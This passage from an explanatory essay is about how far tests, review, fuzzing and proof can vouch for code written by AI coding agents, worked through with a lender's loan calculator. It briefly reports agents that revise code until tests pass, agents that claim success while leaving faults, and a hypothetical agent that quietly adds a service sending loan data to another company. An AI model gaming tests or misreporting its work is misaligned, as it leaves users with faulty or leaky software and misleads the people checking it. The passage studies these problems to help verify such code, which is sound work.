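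Comparing two new calculators doesn't guarantee a very low failure rate either, because separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson found. This can happen just because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of loans are hard, each calculator gets 10% of those wrong, and neither makes mistakes on the rest. Each is then wrong on one loan in 1,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on one loan in a million, but here both are wrong on one in 10,000.

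Butler and Finelli show why a test is unlikely to reveal correlated failures when both programs are very reliable. In one of their examples, two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as independence would predict. Someone could run them for 100 years and most likely never see them fail together.

### What the bound assumes

The 3/n bound applies only to the version of the calculator the lender tested. If a test fails and the agent repairs the calculator, the count restarts at zero, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. The lender also can't rely on the bound if it keeps drawing new samples until one is clean. A calculator with a failure rate of 0.1% passes a sample of 3,000 loans about 5% of the time. If the agent's repairs never lower that rate, the chance of at least one clean sample in 14 is just over half.

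The tests also have to be independent of each other and of the agent's work. Running the same 3,000 loans again adds no evidence, and 200,000 loans with the same rate and term provide little evidence about other rates and terms. To avoid test overfitting, the lender should draw the sample after the agent has finished.

The mix of loans in the tests should match what customers enter. Suppose the agent's calculator wrongly refuses every thirty-year loan, and the lender's test generator picks each term from 1 to 360 months equally often. A run of a thousand tests will pass completely about 6% of the time, and that result would seem to rule out failure rates above 0.3%. If 60% of customers want a thirty-year loan, the actual failure rate is 60%.

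If the test loans have the wrong mix, the lender can sort them into groups and weight each group by its share of real customers, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* suggests. Suppose nine of 900 shorter loans fail and none of 100 thirty-year loans do. The overall failure rate is 0.9%, but if 60% of customers choose thirty years, the weighted estimate is 0.4%. That estimate relies heavily on the thirty-year group, where 100 passes exclude only failure rates above 3%. A clean run gives an estimate of zero whatever the weights, so the lender should check how many loans it tested in each group.

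Hand-picked fixed values don't meet these conditions, because boundary cases such as the zero rate make up a much larger share of those tests than of customers' loans. If twenty hand-picked tests pass, the lender can't conclude that the failure rate is below about 14%, as it could if twenty random loans passed. The lender still needs the hand-picked tests because random ones can miss boundary cases. If the generator picks rates at random in steps of 0.001% up to 20%, a thousand loans have a 95% chance of including none at zero interest.

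Random tests will almost always miss a fault that affects a single loan. If all 720 trillion loans are equally likely to be tested, even 3 billion tests have about a 1 in 240,000 chance of including that loan. Customers will hardly ever enter it either, so the fault may not matter much. But a large program can contain thousands of such faults, and some may do serious damage. In the bound, a payment that is a cent too high and a fault that deletes every saved quote each count as one failure.

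### From a pass to a probability

The 95% in the bound is not the probability that the calculator is good. To work out that probability, the lender needs to estimate how likely the code was to be correct before the test. For a large program, "correct" has to mean free of faults serious enough to justify rejecting it, because almost no large program is perfect.

Suppose the lender thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent's code is correct, and its test suite passes 20% of faulty programs. Out of 100 such programs, the 70 correct ones pass, and so do 6 of the 30 faulty ones. Since 70 of the 76 programs that pass are correct, a pass raises the chance that the code is correct from 70% to 92%. If only 30 of the 100 were correct, 14 of the 70 faulty programs would pass, and the chance after a pass would be 30 out of 44, or 68%.

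In general, if c is the chance of correct code before the test, t the chance that correct code passes and f the chance that faulty code passes, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(correct | pass) = c·t / (c·t + (1 − c)·f)

With t at 100%, the results are:

| Chance before the test | Suite passes 50% of faulty programs | 20% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82% | 92% | 98% |
| 30% | 46% | 68% | 90% |

A pass raises the chance that code is correct only if correct code is more likely to pass than faulty code. This may not hold when a language model writes the tests and gets many of the expected values wrong. According to a simple mathematical model in *CVeDRL* (2026), if a generated test reaches the faulty part of a program half the time, a pass is evidence of correctness only if more than two-thirds of generated tests have the right expected result.

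Neither c nor f is easy to estimate. A mutation score of 80% suggests that f is about 20%, but this is a rough estimate because real faults differ from deliberate ones. The lender can estimate c from the agent's earlier work. If the lender starts with no opinion and all of the agent's last n programs were sound, the chance that the next one is sound is (n + 1)/(n + 2), according to a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for development methods. After ten sound programs out of ten, that is 92%. This assumes that the next job is like the previous ones and that somebody would have noticed if one of the ten was faulty.

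The value of f also depends on how the agent used the tests. If it kept revising the code until every test passed, nearly every program it delivers will pass, including the faulty ones. With f near 100%, a pass leaves the chance at about 70%. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, agents whose last test run had passed were no less likely than other agents to leave unnoticed faults. Of the 184 unnoticed faults where the last run had passed and the agent had claimed success, 93 followed a run of the project's own test suite. The rest followed a run of the agent's own script or a narrower selection of tests.

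A second test suite can help a lot if it misses different faults. If two suites each pass 20% of faulty programs independently, both pass only 4%, and the chance that a passing program is correct rises from 92% to 98%. If the second suite misses exactly the same faults, the chance stays at 92%. Suites written by two AI models are probably somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on a set of standard benchmarks, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

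### Trying again until something passes

Coding agents are cheap enough that a lender can reject one calculator, ask for another from scratch, and continue until one passes. If every attempt is faulty and each has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

A suite that catches 80% of faulty programs will therefore probably let one through within ten attempts. Usually some attempts will be correct, though. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this case. If each attempt is correct and passes with probability a, and passes at all with probability s, the chance of ending up with a correct program after at most N attempts is:

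P(accept a correct program) = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

With a 30% chance of correct code on each attempt and the same test suite, a is 0.30 and s is 0.44:

| Attempts allowed | Lender accepts a correct program | Lender accepts a faulty one | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| 3 | 56% | 26% | 18% |
| 10 | 68% | 32% | 0.3% |

The lender's chance of getting a correct calculator can't rise above a/s, or 68%, however many attempts it allows. This is the same figure that Bayes' theorem gives for one pass. More attempts make the lender more likely to get a calculator that passes, but they don't make that calculator any more likely to be correct.

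The calculation assumes that every job is equally difficult, which is seldom true. In Iyengar's example, an older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had an average solve rate of 27% on 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The figure based on its actual solve rate for each problem is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

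Retrying is more dangerous when jobs vary in difficulty, because the easy jobs soon pass and most later attempts are on hard ones. Suppose each attempt has a 90% chance of being correct on half of the jobs and no chance on the other half, and the suite still passes 20% of faulty programs. If the agent gets one attempt per job, 80% of the accepted programs are correct, but the share falls to 52% if it can retry until a program passes, up to ten attempts in all.

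Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this effect in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They let models retry short programming problems until the code passed the original tests, then checked it with a much larger set of tests. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts, steeply for some models and gradually for others. If accepting a faulty program did four times as much harm as accepting a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. If the harm was greater, it could be best not to try at all. The models are old now, and fewer of the problems would be hard for a stronger one.

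Real agents' attempts aren't independent either. If the agent misreads the sentence about the arrangement fee, it may well misread it the same way every time. In the extreme case, all ten attempts contain the same fault, so the suite either catches it every time or never does. The chance that at least one passes is then 20% instead of 89%. If the agent gets feedback on each failure, test overfitting can raise that chance again.

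The lender should therefore record how many attempts failed before one passed, and check the passing attempt with held-out tests. In the example with easy and hard jobs, a second suite that passes 20% of faulty programs, independently of the first suite, would raise the share of accepted programs that are correct from 52% to 84%.

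## What tests of behaviour leave unexamined

A customer of the lender opens a saved quote at a web address ending in `/quotes/1041`. She changes the number to 1042, and the page shows another customer's loan, with the payment correct to the cent. The lender's tests all pass because each one opens only the quotes it has saved itself.

Functional tests check that a program does what the request asks for. A program can do all of that and still leak data, run slowly, fail when many people use it at once, or be very hard to change.

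### Security

The lender can easily test for this leak once someone has thought of it. A script can sign in as a second customer, request the first customer's quote and check that the server refuses. But the requirement is that nobody can see anyone else's data through any request they could send to the server. Someone has to think of an attack before they can write a test for it with an input and an expected output.

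The 3/n bound from the previous section doesn't help against break-ins either. If the calculator gets one loan in a trillion wrong, customers will almost never enter that loan, but an attacker deliberately searches for a request that works, however rare it is.

Code can produce the correct output and still leak information through its response time. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that wrote Django's password check. When someone tries to log in with a username that doesn't exist, Django deliberately takes as long as a real check would. The agent's version returned immediately if an account existed but had no usable password. The login failed in both cases, but an attacker could identify real usernames by timing the responses.

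That example comes from SusVibes, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built from security repairs in open-source Python projects. For each repair, they took the version of the code just before it and had a language model remove the feature that contained the vulnerability. A coding agent then had to write the feature again from a description that didn't mention the vulnerability. Hidden functional tests checked whether the new code worked, and hidden security tests checked whether the old vulnerability had returned.

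The researchers kept a task only if the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. In each of the 186 tasks, the functional tests, which averaged 67 per task, therefore missed a vulnerability in working code written by a person.

The best agent in the study, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but the code was both working and secure for only 11.8%. Telling the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised the secure share to 15.1%. Asking it to pick the likely weaknesses from a list raised the secure share to 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell to 50%.

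An earlier benchmark, BaxBench, tests the server side of web applications. It runs functional tests on each program a model writes, then attacks the program with real exploits. OpenAI's o1, the best model when the benchmark came out in 2025, got 62% of the programs working. On average, the exploits succeeded against around half of the programs that worked.

Newer models do better. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, keeps testing them on an extended version of SusVibes. The first row below is from Zhao and colleagues, and the others are from Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*:

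| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 20.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |

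Fable 5.1 leads because more of its code works. Among working solutions, those from Opus 5 were secure slightly more often. Functional scores are a poor guide to differences in security. In an earlier edition of Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the Cursor agent produced working code for 84.9% of tasks with either GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, but the code was also secure on 24.0% of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 11.2% with Claude Opus 4.6.

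These scores leave out solutions that the model apparently remembered from training. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that counting them would raise Opus 5's secure share from 32.4% to 46.4%. Leaving them out seems right for the lender, because nobody has published a repair for its new loan page.

Every task in SusVibes involves a feature that a person had previously implemented with a vulnerability, so security mistakes are much easier to make there than in ordinary work. The lender therefore shouldn't conclude that more than half of its own working code will be insecure. But the security tests check only for the vulnerability that somebody found and fixed, so code that passes them may have others.

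Compagna describes a task in which running two steps in the wrong order created a vulnerability. The program html-sanitizer removes dangerous code, such as `<script>` tags, from text that people submit to a website. The vulnerable version cleaned the text first and then converted unusual characters into ordinary ones. An attacker could write a `<script>` tag in the wide characters used with East Asian text. The cleaning step would miss it, and the conversion would then turn it into a working tag.

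### Code that is hard to change

Suppose the agent wrote the payment formula three times, once each for the page, the saved quotes and the spreadsheet export. All three give 1,199.10, so the tests pass. A year later the lender introduces the arrangement fee, and another agent updates the formula everywhere except in the export, which is now wrong. The duplication was there when the lender accepted the program, but it had no effect on what the program did, so no test of behaviour could have found it.

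METR has twice compared test results with the judgement of people who read the code. In *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the developers' tests. METR's researchers read 15 of the resulting changes and judged none of them ready to merge.

Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so that result is less bad than it sounds. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other code quality problems. One got the main function wrong. The researchers guessed that the four would take an average of 26 minutes each to repair. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task.

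In the second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Maintainers decide what goes into a project, and these four came from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. All but 31 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers can disagree about the same code, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of those. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the figure is between half and two-thirds.

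The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each refusal: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke something else, or the code was poor. Only the last is about maintainability. The other two describe false passes, which better tests could have caught. In the study, GPT-5's code was clearly lower in quality than the Claude models' code.

It isn't obvious how much the lender should care about quality in this sense. If only agents will ever work on the calculator, breaking a project's formatting rules does no harm. But METR thinks it somewhat unlikely that such standards matter less for AI, because tidy code helps any large project grow.

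The agents had one attempt at each change and, unlike a human developer, couldn't respond to the reviewers' comments. The models also date from mid-2024 to late 2025. A commenter in the online discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* points out that the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that many people noticed a jump in quality with the Claude Opus models that followed.

Newer benchmarks suggest the gap hasn't closed. The AI company Cognition had maintainers of 36 open-source projects write down what would make them refuse a change. According to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), the resulting benchmark fails a solution that is too slow or changes things it shouldn't, even if its output is correct. Hyrax (2026) reports that the best model in June, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks. By October, the top score on another selection of 100 tasks was 54.6, according to LLM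 Reference's *FrontierCode Main*. Because the tasks and scoring differ, the two scores don't show a fourfold improvement.

In July, Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied on its own benchmark, which counts "tasteful" solutions. Each model produced a tasteful solution on about 35% of the tasks, but often on different ones. At least one model succeeded on 55 tasks, while all three succeeded on only 13.

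The lender can test maintainability indirectly. Before it accepts the calculator, it asks a different agent to make a typical change, such as adding the fee, and then runs all the old tests. If a small change takes many attempts or breaks the saved quotes, the code is probably hard to work with, though one trial covers only one kind of change.

Another benchmark from Snorkel AI follows code through a series of such changes. At the same effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra fully solved similar shares of the steps, 14.29% and 16.33%. But the verbosity score of GPT-5.6 Sol's code was more than twice as high, 0.376 against 0.158. Someone who saw only the test results would have little reason to prefer either model's code.

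### Speed, memory and many users at once

Speed is easier to test, because a test can check a time limit like any other expected result. The lender can require the page to show a payment within a second. Without such a limit, a slow program passes, just as Claude's C compiler passed most test suites even though the programs it produced ran slowly.

The test also needs a realistic amount of data. Suppose the program looks for duplicates by comparing every saved quote with every other. Ten quotes need 45 comparisons, and 100,000 need about 5 billion. A test with ten quotes will finish instantly and won't reveal the slowdown. The lender can find it without reading the code by doubling the number of quotes several times and timing each run. If the time roughly quadruples with each doubling, the page will become unusable as the business grows.

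Memory problems take longer to appear. If the program fails to release 50 kilobytes after each calculation, a suite of 1,000 tests uses 50 megabytes, which nobody is likely to notice. A server with two gigabytes to spare will run out after 40,000 calculations, or about ten months after launch at 50,000 quotes a year. A script can catch this early by running 100,000 calculations and checking that memory use levels off.

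Faults that depend on simultaneous use are much harder to rule out. A load test, which sends many requests at once, can reveal them, and Hacktron used a small one to demonstrate the mixed-up logins in vinext. But if two requests each consist of ten steps, the steps can interleave in 184,756 orders. The test covers only some of these, mostly the common ones, and the harmful order may occur only on the customers' busier server. A clean load test is therefore good evidence that the site can handle the traffic, but weak evidence that two customers can never interfere with each other.

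### Things nobody asked for

A program may also do something extra. For example, the agent might have added a visitor-counting service that sends every loan amount to another company, and the page would look the same.

The lender can run the program in an isolated environment, list the files before and after, and record every connection the program tries to make. The lender can also enter an unusual name, such as "Quillfeather", and search the files, logs and network traffic for it. This search would catch a program that writes customers' names into a log anyone can open, but not one that scrambles the names first.

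The same search is useful for deletion. A test can easily check that a deleted quote disappears from the list, but copies may remain in a backup or an exported file. In a benchmark from Ruby on Rails (2026), a project that maintains a popular web framework, models had to write code that erased a user's account, and they succeeded in 8 of 24 runs. The benchmark's developers note that the task has no clear stopping point.

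Monitoring shows only what the program did during the tests, and code that misbehaves only under a rare condition can pass every test. Keeping the restrictions in place after launch is therefore safer. If the server blocks all outgoing connections except the ones the lender has approved, the program can't contact anyone else, even if no test ever triggered an attempt. It could still send the wrong data over an approved connection.

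### Reading the code

Someone who reads the code can find faults that nobody thought to test for. Another of Compagna's examples comes from Home Assistant, a program that controls lights and appliances in people's homes. Anyone on the network could read its error log without logging in. A tester would find this only by thinking to request the log, but it is visible in the code, where the log's page skips the login check.

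Reading all the code takes a lot of time and money, though. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 2,500 hours to read the million lines of the Bun port, which is well over a year of full-time work. Haynes makes a similar calculation for Fable 5.1's run on the security tasks, which produced 156 working patches for $672. At half an hour per patch and $100 an hour, reading them would cost $7,800, and the reader would have to go through all 156 because the 67 secure ones look no different from the outside. The reading times are assumptions, and Haynes works for a company with a product to sell, but the basic problem is real. When code is cheaper to produce, there is more of it to read, as reviewers at the company studied by He and colleagues found.

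People also miss things when they read code. To build a reliable list of the vulnerabilities in 41 test programs, Appen's *Security Benchmark* used two experts to examine each program separately and a third to settle their differences. The final list includes vulnerabilities that only one of the first two had found. In METR's study, maintainers refused 32% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged, so the verdict may also depend on who reads the code.

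Reviewers can save time by reading only the risky parts, such as the code for logins, payments and deleting data. This works if they know where the risk is. In Home Assistant, the login code worked correctly, and the fault was in the code that published the log file. A better rule might be to read all the code that receives data from outside the program or sends data out, but someone would first have to find it all.

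Review by a second model costs much less than review by a person. The delivery company DoorDash measured how many known problems its AI reviewer found in 105 cases, giving a critical problem eight times the weight of a minor one. The reviewer, which uses one model to look for problems and another to judge them, scored 53.6%. A single model scored 30.7%.

Results for security are similarly mixed. On Appen's list of 141 vulnerabilities, even the best of 21 models missed nearly four in ten. If a program has five vulnerabilities and a reviewer has an independent 60% chance of finding each one, the reviewer will find all five only 8% of the time. The leading model scores 35.58 on Vercel's *DeepsecBench*, which also penalises false alarms, and 80.36% on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which covers patching as well as finding bugs. These scores differ so much that none is a good estimate of what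 a model would find in the lender's code.

A model reviewer can also miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code, so a review that finds no problems is weak evidence that the code has none. Model review can still be useful. The Claude reviewers of the Bun port, for example, found a serious memory fault in code that had compiled.

### Static analysis, fuzzing and proof

A static analyser is a program that examines source code without running it. Rust's compiler does a form of this when it rejects code that might use memory it has already released. The analyser doesn't need an input, so it can find a fault in a line that no test reaches. The lender can run it without being able to read the code.

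An analyser finds only the kinds of fault that someone has written a rule for. A rule might forbid putting text from a visitor straight into a database command. No general rule requires the arrangement fee to be included in the amount borrowed, so a calculator that shows 1,204.66 would pass. Many analysers also raise false alarms, which someone has to investigate. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, several new tools pass the analyser's warnings to a language model for closer examination, and some have a second agent try to disprove each finding.

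Fuzzing, which Stenström used on his HTML parser, supplies inputs that nobody would think of. A tester who looks only for crashes needs no expected results, which makes fuzzing good at finding memory errors. It works only when a fault has a visible symptom, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would miss both a wrong payment and the fast reply in Django's login. It can find more with a rule to check, such as "a second customer never receives the first one's quote", but someone has to supply that rule.

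Formal proof comes closest to what Dijkstra wanted. Someone writes the requirement in mathematical language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that the code meets it for every permitted input. For the calculator, the requirement might be that the payment equals the formula's result, rounded to the nearest cent, for every amount, rate and term the lender offers. A proof would cover all 720 trillion loans, so it would rule out even faults too rare for random tests to find.

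However, the proof shows only that the code meets the statement, and the statement can be wrong. If its writer wrongly spread the fee over the months, the checker will confirm that 1,204.66 is right. A statement about payments also doesn't cover response times or who can open a saved quote. The lender has to trust the proof checker, as well as the compiler and hardware used to run the finished code. Someone also has to check that the proof is about the right thing. VERT's formal check, for example, stopped before it compared anything. An agent could write much of the proof, but a lender that can't read code may find the mathematical statement no easier to read.

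### When to read

The best argument for reading the code is that tests cover only the dangers someone thought of, while an attacker or an unlucky customer can find others. Kelley's criticism of the Bun port is partly this kind of argument. The case for reading is strongest for software that attackers have reason to target or whose mistakes nobody can undo. That includes systems that hold other people's money or medical records, control machinery, or are part of thousands of other programs.

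The best argument against reading the code is that the same hours may do more good elsewhere. A reader who finds every fault in today's version has learned little about next month's, which an agent may have rewritten from scratch. A new test runs on every later version with almost no extra work, and a block on network connections also stays in place. This argument is strongest for programs with clear inputs and outputs, a trusted reference to compare with, and mistakes that are easy to fix. One developer in the discussion mentioned above merges everything unread on a one-person project and deals with the problems later, which seems reasonable if nobody else depends on the project.

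The lender's software has parts of both kinds. The payment calculation takes three numbers and returns one, and the lender can check it against the branch calculator on as many loans as it likes. If that code runs separately, without access to the database or the internet, there is little reason to read it. In the code that signs customers in and fetches their quotes, a single request that the tests missed could expose everyone's data. The lender should pay a security specialist to read that part and try to break into it. If that costs too much, the lender can remove the saved quotes and store nothing about its customers, so that there is no customer data to leak.
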